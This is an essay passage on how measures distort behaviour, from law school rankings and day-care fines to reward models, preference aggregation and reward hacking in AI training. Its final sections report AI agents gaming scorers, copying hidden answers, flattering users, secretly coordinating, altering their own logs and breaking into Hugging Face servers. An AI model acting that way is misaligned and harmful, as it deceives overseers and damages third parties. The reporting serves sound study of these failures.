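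Espeland and Sauder call such responses reactivity, meaning that people change what they do because someone is measuring them. They identified two main mechanisms, which they discuss in the interview *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021). The first is the self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose that two schools are equally good, but by chance one ranks 50th, at the bottom of the top tier, and the other 51st. Applicants with high test scores choose the first school, so its next class has better scores than the other's, and this real difference counts in the following ranking.

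The second mechanism is commensuration. The magazine applied one formula to all law schools, including those set up for public service or for people whom the profession had long excluded. The formula gave no credit for these missions, so a school could drop in the ranking for doing well at one. According to Nguyen's summary of *Engines of Anxiety*, Espeland and Sauder's 2016 book, most schools have since abandoned their distinctive missions.

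Deans had not generally come to believe in the rankings. Most of the administrators interviewed thought them harmful, and deans described being trapped between their own judgement and a formula they doubted. They adjusted because applicants, donors and employers were watching the rankings. ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says* reports that most schools had adopted strategies to manipulate their position. This is evidence that the schools' behaviour changed, and Nguyen too classifies them as a case of bad incentives.

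But a school's priorities can change even if nobody there changes their mind. Some associate deans knew colleagues who had lost their jobs because their numbers were too low, and people who were good at managing numbers were taking over these posts. Candidates for dean had to explain what they would do about the school's ranking or reputation. Sauder wondered whether deans who had never known a time without rankings would question them less, but he called this an empirical question.

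Nguyen uses the students as an example of value capture. He reports Espeland and Sauder's finding that most applicants seemed to care about rank for its own sake and assumed the goal was to get into the "best" school on the list. Admissions data confirm that rank affects where people apply and enrol, but cannot show why. Employers care about rank too, so an applicant who only wants a good job also has reason to follow the list closely. To tell the two motives apart, a researcher would need to know what applicants would choose if employers ignored the rankings.

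In 2021 Espeland saw no sign that anyone would seriously disrupt the rankings. In November 2022 the law schools at Yale and Harvard announced that they would stop giving the magazine their data, and dozens of others followed. The magazine kept ranking them using public information, but gave less weight to reputation and entry grades and more to graduates' jobs and bar exam results. The boycott suggests that some deans had kept aims of their own through three decades of rankings. Yale had also always ranked first, so it had less to fear from leaving than a school ranked 51st.

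### Managers who take the measure for the strategy

Accounting researchers study a related mistake called surrogation, in which managers treat a measure of their firm's strategy as if it were the strategy. For example, a firm whose strategy is to satisfy its customers might pay managers according to a survey score. A manager who surrogates believes that a high score means the customers are happy, while one who games the score knows that they are unhappy.

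In two experiments, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012, *Lost in translation*) found that surrogation was less common when a firm paid managers on several measures of the same strategic aim. This is probably because the measures sometimes conflict, so managers remember that none of them is the aim itself. The law school research is consistent with this. Several publications rank business schools, and business school deans told Sauder and Espeland that the resulting ambiguity made small changes in rank matter less and made outsiders somewhat more sceptical.

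The experiments are evidence that a pay scheme can change how managers think, as well as how hard they work. But surrogation is a false belief about what the strategy is, and the manager in the example may still want satisfied customers. If he does, customer complaints give him a reason to change course, whereas a fully captured manager would care only about the score.

### Late parents at day-care centres

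A penalty can also weaken a motive that people already had. Economists call this crowding out. The best-known example is a study by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). They recorded how many parents collected their children late at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over twenty weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. Lateness roughly doubled at those centres but did not rise at the four without a fine. In week 17 the six centres dropped the fine, but lateness stayed high.

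Unlike with the Kenyan prizes, the new behaviour outlasted the incentive. That still doesn't prove that the parents' values had changed, and Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations that both fit the records of arrival times. Parents may have felt that the teachers were doing them a favour by waiting, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy. Or they may not have known what would happen if they were often late, and concluded from the small fine that nothing worse would. In that case they had learned something about the centre but still wanted the same things.

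The study is also narrower than its fame suggests, since it covered only six centres with fines, all in one city. A fine of $50 might well have brought the parents in on time. The study is also not an example of value capture, because no parent adopted the fine as an aim. If the first explanation is right, a price can weaken a sense of obligation without replacing it with a new value.

### If all values come from other people, what is wrong with a metric?

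People learn most of their values from parents, friends and the society around them, so a metric can't be faulted merely for coming from outside. Nguyen agrees. A friend taught him to love jazz, but she would have been disappointed if ten years later he had loved exactly what she loved in it. He started with her guidance and then developed his own taste. In value capture, people adopt an outside version of a value without adapting it.

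According to this reply, the problem is rigidity, which is not unique to numbers. A religious code or a family's insistence on a medical career can be just as rigid, and Nguyen grants that value capture takes many forms besides metrics. Metrics differ because they have to be rigid to work. A parent can listen to objections and relent, but if each applicant could adjust the ranking formula to suit herself, the rankings would no longer share a common scale.

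Another objection is that simple measures help people act on values they already hold. Many people buy a Fitbit because they want to exercise and know that they won't without a push. Nguyen grants this. He doesn't claim that capture is always wrong, only that it has a drawback people tend to overlook. Whether a Fitbit wearer has been captured depends on whether she would keep chasing her step count if walking started to hurt her knees.

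Public measures can also expose favouritism. Before the rankings, according to Nguyen's summary, applicants learned about law schools by reading about their missions, visiting and talking to people. This must have been easier for those with money to travel and lawyers in the family. A minority of the administrators whom Sauder and Espeland interviewed thought rankings gave outsiders useful information and pushed schools to improve. The rankings also gave outsiders grounds to challenge a dean's decisions. Most administrators regretted the rankings' effects, but limiting officials' discretion helps where they have been using it to do favours.

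This benefit does not require anyone to adopt the measure as a value. A rule that admits applicants by test score stops a dean from favouring a donor's child, even if the dean doesn't think test scores are what matters in a lawyer.

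## Can what people want from an AI system be written as one score?

Value capture replaces richer aims that a person already has, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a number. Developers train a system to raise that number, so it has to include everything they want the system to learn this way. Under the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004, this is no real limitation, because "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a reward received over time.

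### The conditions for a single reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, neither confirmed nor refuted the claim, but worked out which goals it holds for. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is the full sequence of what a system observes and does, and between gambles over histories. They proved that a suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

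- Completeness: of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives if a coin toss might replace either of them with the same third option.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal indifference: putting the same first step in front of two histories multiplies the gap in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

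The first four come from the standard theory of rational choice, and they guarantee a number for each whole history. Calculating it might require remembering everything that has happened. The fifth lets developers split the number into rewards for single steps:

value of a history = reward for the first step + factor × value of the rest

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found simple tasks that no step-by-step reward can express, if it depends only on the current situation and action. In one of them, a system faces two situations and should take each of two actions once. Suppose that a robot guards either the north or the south gate each morning and each afternoon. Its owner wants it to cover both gates every day, in either order. She can choose four rewards: a for north and b for south in the morning, c for north and d for south in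 the afternoon. The possible days then earn:

North, then south: a + d

South, then north: b + c

North twice: a + c

South twice: b + d

The rewards for the two good days add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the rewards for the two bad days, so the owner can't choose rewards that make both good days score higher than both bad ones. The task breaks the fifth condition because her preference between the afternoon patrols reverses when the morning patrol changes. She can fix this by having the robot record where it spent the morning and letting the afternoon reward depend on that record. This gets harder for longer tasks because the number of possible records grows very quickly.

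Abel and colleagues also drew tasks at random in tiny simulated environments, typically with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks could not be expressed by any reward. Given a task and an environment, their algorithm finds a suitable reward if one exists and correctly reports when none does. But even when a task can be expressed in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

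More memory does not help with every goal. Suppose the owner of a driverless taxi wants as many trips as possible, provided that the daily chance of an accident is at most 1 in 1,000. Plan A gives 20 trips and no risk. Plan B gives 30 trips but a risk of 2 in 1,000, so she prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the taxi stays in the garage. Plan A then averages 10 trips with no risk, and plan B averages 15 trips with a risk of 1 in 1,000, which is within her limit, so she prefers B. Her preference breaks independence because it reversed when the same coin toss was added to both plans. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example. She would satisfy independence if she valued avoiding an accident at a fixed number of trips, but that is a different goal from keeping the risk under a strict limit.

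The other conditions can fail too. If Raz was right that neither a career in law nor one in music is better, and that the two aren't equal either, a person choosing between them has incomplete preferences. And the majority ranking of hospitals by Priya, Tom and Ruth was circular, although each person's own ranking was consistent. So a single reward may exist for one person with orderly aims but not for that person's group. The theorem also gives developers no way to find the reward when they can't ask anyone to rank whole histories.

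### From two answers to a score

Developers of chatbots ask people for something easier, namely which of two answers is better. To turn many such choices into scores, they fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every answer a score r and assumes that:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here e is about 2.718. Only the gap between the scores matters. If 75 per cent of raters prefer A to B, the gap is the natural logarithm of 75 ÷ 25, or about 1.1. If 75 per cent also prefer B to C, the model puts A about 2.2 above C and predicts that 90 per cent will prefer A to C. The best-fitting scores make the recorded choices most probable. In practice a reward model produces the scores.

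The developers then train the system to maximize its average score minus the KL penalty for moving away from the original model. If they multiply that penalty by 0.1, perfect training multiplies the odds between two answers by e^(gap ÷ 0.1), where the gap is the difference between their scores. If one answer scores 0.3 higher than the other, its odds against the other increase by a factor of about 20. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the system directly on the comparisons, but the best-known method for this relies on the same formula.

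The formula treats disagreement as noise around a shared opinion. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that one comparison per rater can't distinguish people who are all nearly indifferent from people evenly split between strong opposing views.

### What the score does with disagreement

Suppose that 100 raters judge three answers. Sixty rank them A, B, C and forty rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B, and the same majority prefers A to C. The Borda count, the points rule from the hospital example (2 for first place, 1 for second), produces a different winner:

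A: 60 × 2 = 120

B: 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140

C: 40 × 1 = 40

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that standard preference learning ranks answers the way a Borda count does. Their proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

The reason is that the best-fitting scores match each answer's average success rate, even when they get individual contests wrong. With C's score set at 0, the best fit here gives B about 1.55 and A about 1.24. Those scores predict that A will beat B 42 per cent of the time and C 78 per cent. The true figures are 60 and 60, which have the same total. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the answer with the best average record, which is also the Borda winner, gets the top score. Here that answer is B, although 60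 per cent of raters chose A over B. B's score is about 0.3 higher than A's, enough for the training described above to raise the odds of B over A about twentyfold.

Putting B first may be sensible, since everyone ranks it first or second, while forty people put A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring compromise answers over divisive ones, at the risk of favouring bland answers over distinctive ones. But C comes immediately below B on every list, so it could be a clumsier paraphrase of B. In that case, B wins because someone added a rewording that nobody prefers to the original. If the developers had shown raters only A and B, A would have won by 60 to 40.

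In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) call such near-duplicates clones and expect them to be common among chatbot answers. Researchers have since devised a version of the fitting procedure that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. It protects the scores against near-copies, provided the developers can first define how to measure the similarity of two answers.

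### Does the Borda result describe real systems?

Some developers change the rule unintentionally, through a step that looks like tidying the data. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects replace the raters' split votes with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. That turns the method into the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A becomes the winner.

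A real reward model also can't set each answer's score independently, because the same internal settings produce all the scores. In the idealised setting, an answer that every rater prefers to another always gets the higher score. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that a restricted reward model can reverse even a unanimous preference, because fitting the other comparisons reduces its total error more. The Borda result is therefore a good guide to what the method is meant to achieve, but it does not predict how any particular system will rank two answers.

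The scores may not rank answers by their average benefit to raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that they do if raters' departures from the average follow the same reasonably well-behaved pattern for every answer, but they also gave a case where the rankings differ. A company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20 per cent of customers gain 10 points from hearing about the grant and the rest lose 1. Mentioning it then benefits customers by an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But 80 per cent of the comparisons go against mentioning the grant, so the assistant learns to leave it out.

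No method of fitting scores can solve this in general, because the comparisons do not record how much each person gains or loses. Asking raters for more information can help. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to distinguish broad approval from polarised opinion. Siththaranjan and colleagues note a danger in giving full weight to strong feelings, which is that the people with the most extreme preferences would have the most influence.

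### Keeping several scores

Any alternative to a single score must still determine which of two answers training should make more likely, and doing so can mean going back to a single number. One option is to keep a separate score for each thing the developers want. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with a public set of comparisons. Raters had judged half of them by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a system to misbehave. They also measured how often each model's scores matched raters' judgments about which answer to an ordinary question was more helpful.

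| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The harmlessness model avoids nearly all the harmful answers but is no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The combined model does fairly well on helpfulness but is much easier to fool than the harmlessness model. Scoring helpfulness and harmlessness separately would show the conflict between them, which a combined score hides.

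Separate scores require raters to say which criterion they are using, and someone still has to combine the scores. Combining them with fixed weights produces a single score again. If the developers instead give harmlessness absolute priority, so that no gain in helpfulness justifies even the slightest loss of harmlessness, their preferences violate continuity and no single score can represent them.

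Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores, which is wider where the data conflict. When they judged answers by the bottom 1 per cent of that range, the better of two such models preferred harmful answers only 13.4 per cent of the time, and its agreement on helpfulness was 66.2 per cent. This method needs no labels for the criteria, but it still reduces each answer to one cautious score.

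Developers can also score answers separately for different groups by training a reward model for each group of raters. Users can then choose among the resulting systems or see several answers. No group has to accept another group's score, but each group still has a single score despite disagreements among its members. Halpern and colleagues warn that matching a system to each user may reinforce the views that person already holds. Matching also doesn't help with a decision that everyone has to share.

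### Choosing a voting rule on purpose

If training applies a voting rule anyway, developers could at least choose which one. In a proposal by Conitzer and colleagues, several people rank the same answers, a rule chosen in advance combines their rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. Another of their proposals doesn't use a score for the group. When a user asks a question, the system drafts many answers, predicts how each person in a representative sample would rate them, and gives the answer that wins the simulated vote. This method still uses a score for each simulated person, and its outcome depends on how well the system predicts those people's ratings.

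Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect method, and the choice between imperfect ones can decide which option wins. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known rules each pick a different winner. Under some rules, people can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the sixty raters who prefer A had claimed to like B least, A would have won the Borda count with 120 points, against 100 for C and 80 for B. Conitzer and colleagues use ratings out of 10 to show how much the effect of misreporting depends on the rule. If two people rate an answer 6 and a third honestly rates it 3, the average is 5. The third can lower the average to 4 by reporting 0, but the median stays at 6 either way.

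Nash learning comes closer to doing without scores. It trains a system so that, on average, raters would prefer its answers to those of any rival system at least half the time. With the 100 raters, it would always give A, which beats both alternatives. With a circular majority like that of Priya, Tom and Ruth, it would give each option a third of the time. The method doesn't have to rank the answers in a single order. Training still raises a number, the chance of beating a rival, but that number describes a pair of answers rather than a single answer. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, when each rater contributes one comparison, essentially no other method can guarantee a smaller worst-case loss of average benefit. Exact copies of an answer don't change the result, though near-copies still can.

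### Written principles and the grader behind them

Laboratories also state what they want in ordinary language. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and in January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, by Mor, Abend and colleagues, describes the constitution as an 84-page document that discusses the reasons for its values. Earlier versions listed standalone rules, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026). Anthropic argues in *Claude's new constitution* that explaining its reasons makes training more likely to produce good values.

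A system that has learned why a rule exists may handle a case nobody foresaw, where a list of rules would give no guidance. Outsiders can also read and dispute a document, which they can't do with the internal settings of a reward model.

However, training has to connect the document to the system's behaviour, and the original version of this method, called constitutional AI, does so with a score. Conitzer and colleagues describe how a second model reads some of the principles, a question and two answers, and states which answer fits the principles better. The developers record the probability it assigned to each choice and train a reward model on these probabilities. An AI grader replaces the human rater, but the reward model still gives each answer a single number.

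Anthropic currently seems to use a mixture of methods. InfoQ reports that the company uses the constitution to generate example conversations, guidance for particular situations, and rankings of responses. The examples and guidance can include reasons, but a ranking gives only the order of the responses. To the extent that training relies on rankings, it scores a system against the grader's reading of the constitution, and the system can score well by exploiting mistakes in that reading.

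Principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness also conflict, and the grader has to balance them without stated weights. Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating the principles as voters. The system would learn to rate answers by each principle separately, then combine the ratings by a rule that people can inspect. This makes the trade-off visible, but it turns the principles back into numbers. It also does not settle who chooses the principles. Anthropic's researchers admitted that they had put together their first set in a "fairly ad-hoc way".

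### Thick models of value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, think that preferences and plain text are both unsuitable for representing what people value. A preference records that someone chose to keep scrolling, but not whether they did so out of interest or compulsion. Text can hold more information, but its form doesn't distinguish a value from a slogan. They propose "thick models of value", structured descriptions that limit what can count as a value and connect each value to the reasons for it. They compare this to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without deciding what anyone should say.

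The difference is clearest when people disagree. Suppose one group wants free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another wants limits on harmful speech because it threatens people's dignity. Preference data would show only two opposite rankings, which developers can average but not discuss. A thick model would keep the reasons, so people could look for a policy that serves both truth and dignity. Edelman and colleagues also want to align institutions along with the AI systems those institutions use. In their example, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure for the recommender system, daily active users for the company and quarterly revenue for investors, and each step loses more of what the user wanted.

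The diagnosis is persuasive, but the remedy is hard to assess. Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples. It also requires someone to decide which desires are values and which are fads or addictions, a kind of judgement they criticise preference-based methods for having to borrow from outside. Builders of thick models make these judgements openly, which is an improvement, but people will disagree about the judgements as they do about weights.

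It is also unclear whether a thick model would remove the single score from training. Edelman and colleagues imagine an assistant that asks about a user's health goals and learns that she wants "vitality and joy" rather than the longest possible life. The assistant could use that description directly in the conversation, without a score. But to train it to give better advice of this kind, its developers would need to judge which of two answers better serves vitality and joy, and they would enter that judgement into the training procedure as a grade or a ranking.

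## What do AI systems do with a flawed score?

However developers grade a system's answers, training makes highly graded answers more likely, including those graded highly by mistake. Reward hacking is a form of gaming in which an AI system earns a high reward or score without doing what its developers intended.

An AI system that writes software can exploit faulty automatic tests by writing a program that contains only the answers to them. If people or a reward model do the grading, it can please the judge instead, for example by padding its answers because raters tend to prefer long ones. If it can reach the computer that does the grading, it can also interfere with how the score is produced, perhaps by rewriting the tests. These last two methods can overlap, since an answer that contains hidden instructions to an AI judge partly plays to the judge and partly interferes with the grading.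 In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the research, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that as systems become more capable, they progress from surface tricks such as padding to interfering with the grading.

None of this requires a plan, since a system can stumble on a trick that training then reinforces.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

Developers had often seen a system's reward-model score keep rising while its answers got worse, but measuring this meant paying people to judge enormous numbers of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided that cost by using a large reward model instead of people. They called it the gold model and treated its score as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 comparisons judged by the gold model, optimized a language model to score well on one of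 these smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model. This let them observe both the goal G, which was the gold score, and the measure M, which was the smaller model's score.

They applied the pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the smaller reward model picks its favourite. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Gao and colleagues measured the pressure by a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and found that these formulas fitted the results:

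best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The original model's average gold score counts as 0. The number α determines how much the early pressure gains, and β how quickly the gains wear off. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1) ÷ n. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the results are:

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gold score |
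|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing the highest-scoring answer from 60,000 instead of 100 loses a third of the gain, even though the smaller reward model gives the chosen answers higher scores. With about 24 million answers, the chosen answer would be no better than the first one generated.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. It fit the new results too, which is stronger evidence than fitting a curve to known results. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their scores stayed useful for longer. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The decline did not start earlier with larger language models. In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty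 had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warned that this might depend on the training settings.

They attributed the fall in the gold score mainly to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal failure, in which training leads to answers unlike any the reward model learned from. For example, a reward model that has seen only moderately long answers, among which longer ones tended to be better, may go on rewarding length when the extra words add nothing. They reasoned that selecting for luck would not make the gold score fall if the errors were normally distributed and independent of quality.

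The language models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might not hold for systems that could. Their set-up also treats the gold model as right by definition, so it leaves out any gap between what judges approve and what people want. As an example of such a gap, they cited a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it.

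### What later research confirmed and changed

Training directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the standard and found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with half the typical error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for response length did not stop the decline in performance and may have made it worse.

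Retraining the reward model on fresh judgements helps, but less each time. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β × d × log k to the final gold score. Going from two rounds to four therefore adds only as much as going from one to two. Wang and colleagues cite a later study of repeated retraining that also found diminishing gains.

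*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), against 6 billion in 2022. It related the result to the number of comparisons M and the KL divergence K that training may use up:

performance is roughly proportional to √(the smaller of log M and K)

Once K exceeds log M, more training helps only with more comparisons. Squaring M only doubles log M, so going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million would raise the ceiling by about 41 per cent. This formula levels off where the earlier ones turn down, but it accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the data.

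Wang and colleagues call the eventual decline in quality "a structural guarantee", which is too strong. A decline is common in experiments, but it need not happen when the errors are light-tailed and independent.

### An update that flattered its users

A change to ChatGPT showed what happens when an answer pleases the judge but is bad for the person, which experiments with a gold model cannot show. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind the chatbot, and on 28 April began to withdraw it. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

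*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the company's explanation. OpenAI trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company said that in this update it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone who has just quarrelled with their sister may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that takes their side, and nobody asks them a month later whether the advice was good.

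This is OpenAI's own diagnosis of a single update, so it doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But it fits the research Wang and colleagues review on models padding answers and agreeing with users. In one study they cite, answers grew longer during training, and length alone accounted for a large part of the apparent improvement.

### Does hacking spread from one task to others?

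Wang and colleagues report evidence that a trick sometimes spreads beyond the task where the system learned it. Systems trained on seemingly harmless shortcuts can develop a general tendency to look for whatever the evaluator will accept, and some go on to deceive evaluators or conceal what they are doing. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow fault produces broader behaviour that nobody intended.

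*Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites *School of Reward Hacks*, which reports that hacking harmless tasks generalises to misaligned behaviour. It also cites *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a November 2025 study by Anthropic researchers that looks for the same effect in the kind of reinforcement learning companies use.

How developers describe the hack to the system seems to matter. In a method called inoculation prompting, they instruct a model to misbehave during training, and two of the cited studies report better behaviour after the instruction is removed. A plausible reason is that a system practises disobedience when it cheats against instructions, but not when it has been told to cheat. *Conditional misalignment* warns, though, that common remedies can hide the wider misbehaviour until something in the situation triggers it, so a system may pass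 ordinary tests and still misbehave elsewhere.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, from August 2026, describes cheating during the training of its agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI asked one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a positive reward. This sort of cheating increased over the training runs that OpenAI reviewed, though most of it was less dramatic, such as finding answers on public websites.

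It is sometimes unclear whether an agent has cheated. OpenAI told another agent to publish a post showing a particular time on a test website, but the page had no setting for the time. The agent took control of its machine and changed the time. This satisfied the literal instruction in a way OpenAI had not meant to allow, and training rewarded it. OpenAI points out that developers often want an agent to find a shortcut, which makes it hard to decide during training which shortcuts to allow.

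### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program using one specified weakness. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated what happened with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and obtained login credentials and some internal data.

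ExploitGym's creators had unintentionally made many of the tasks impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22 per cent, yet OpenAI found that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. An unsolved task was therefore nearly fifty times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work for longer were also more likely to join in.

Agents of this kind write out their reasoning before they act, and METR read these records to find out why they attacked Hugging Face. The agents had discovered how to produce the correct answer to any task without doing the task. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026), one of its authors, says this took them under four hours. But in their reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. They tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it, which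 led to the attack. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers.

METR classified the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main reason was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions for about 30. OpenAI's report emphasises the search for solutions, which would mean the agents were trying to copy the answers. In METR's account, they were mostly trying to influence how the score was produced. Many agents gave both reasons, however, and METR found the categories hard to separate.

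METR's figures come from an AI classifier whose work the investigators had no time to check closely. They spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand records to review, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. They acknowledged that the model might have misled them, but noticed no case in which it lied.

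The agents' own records could have been unreliable too. At least a fifth of the agents expressed interest in altering the record of their actions. About 7 per cent of the records contained alterations, all of them small trials as far as METR could tell. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people.

### Are narrow metrics the root cause?

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (5 October 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that the trouble comes from how laboratories train models, not from the models being too advanced. Training them to raise imperfect numbers such as user approval, engagement, completed tasks and benchmark results, he argues, produces a "distorted intelligence" that cheats, flatters and hides its mistakes. He also suspects that retraining a whole general-purpose model for each new task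 makes the problem worse, because each narrow skill may unpredictably distort the rest of its behaviour. He would prefer models confined to well-defined areas, with simpler metrics that are harder to game.

OpenAI's report supports the central part of this. Training rewarded agents for copying hidden answers and for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, and both behaviors became more common as training continued. The GPT-4o update also fits this pattern, with approval as the narrow metric.

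Some agents in the incident, however, gave up their own chance of a pass so that others could learn about the scorer, which is odd for a system that narrowly pursues its own score. Many wrote in their reasoning that they had no chance left to lose, but one agreed to end its run early with a very large budget remaining. According to OpenAI, it had trained its models to work together when given a tool for this, and the habit carried over to agents that were supposed to work alone. Reward may still be responsible, but here the rewarded behaviour was cooperation, which developers had good reason to want.

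The impossible tasks are another reason not to blame the score's narrowness alone. Agents could pass those tasks only by cheating, and a broader score that still required a pass would have left the same incentive. The agents also lacked the usual safeguards. When OpenAI repeated the evaluation with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, attempts to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The training had not changed, so whether the tendency led to an attack depended heavily on the conditions.

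Acemoglu is therefore right that flawed scores contributed, but no one has shown that they were the "root cause". Neither report compares models trained on narrow metrics with otherwise similar models trained on something else, or specialised models with general ones. METR's remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence about training comes only from OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to examine whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

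### Are machines like people in this respect?

People and AI systems both shift their effort to whatever earns the score. The teacher in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model neglects reasoning when her bonus depends on basic skills, and a chatbot trained on thumbs-up neglects whatever users don't reward immediately. Both also cheat more when they are unlikely to succeed honestly. In Chicago, the new penalties increased cheating mainly in low-scoring classes, and at OpenAI, models cheated mainly on tasks that no model had solved.

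AI systems learn to exploit a flawed score much faster than people do. The Kenyan schools took until the second year to get most of what they could out of the prize formula, while the agents could fake any answer within hours. Agents also share what they find. Once one agent had posted a working method of attack, hundreds dropped other work to use it. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours joined the attack. The staff of a typical bank or school system probably vary more, because they are not copies of a few models. But the 90 per cent figure covers only agents that were already exchanging ways to cheat. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents in all, the 700 attackers were 3.5 per cent of them, which is no higher than the share of Chicago classrooms with serious cheating.

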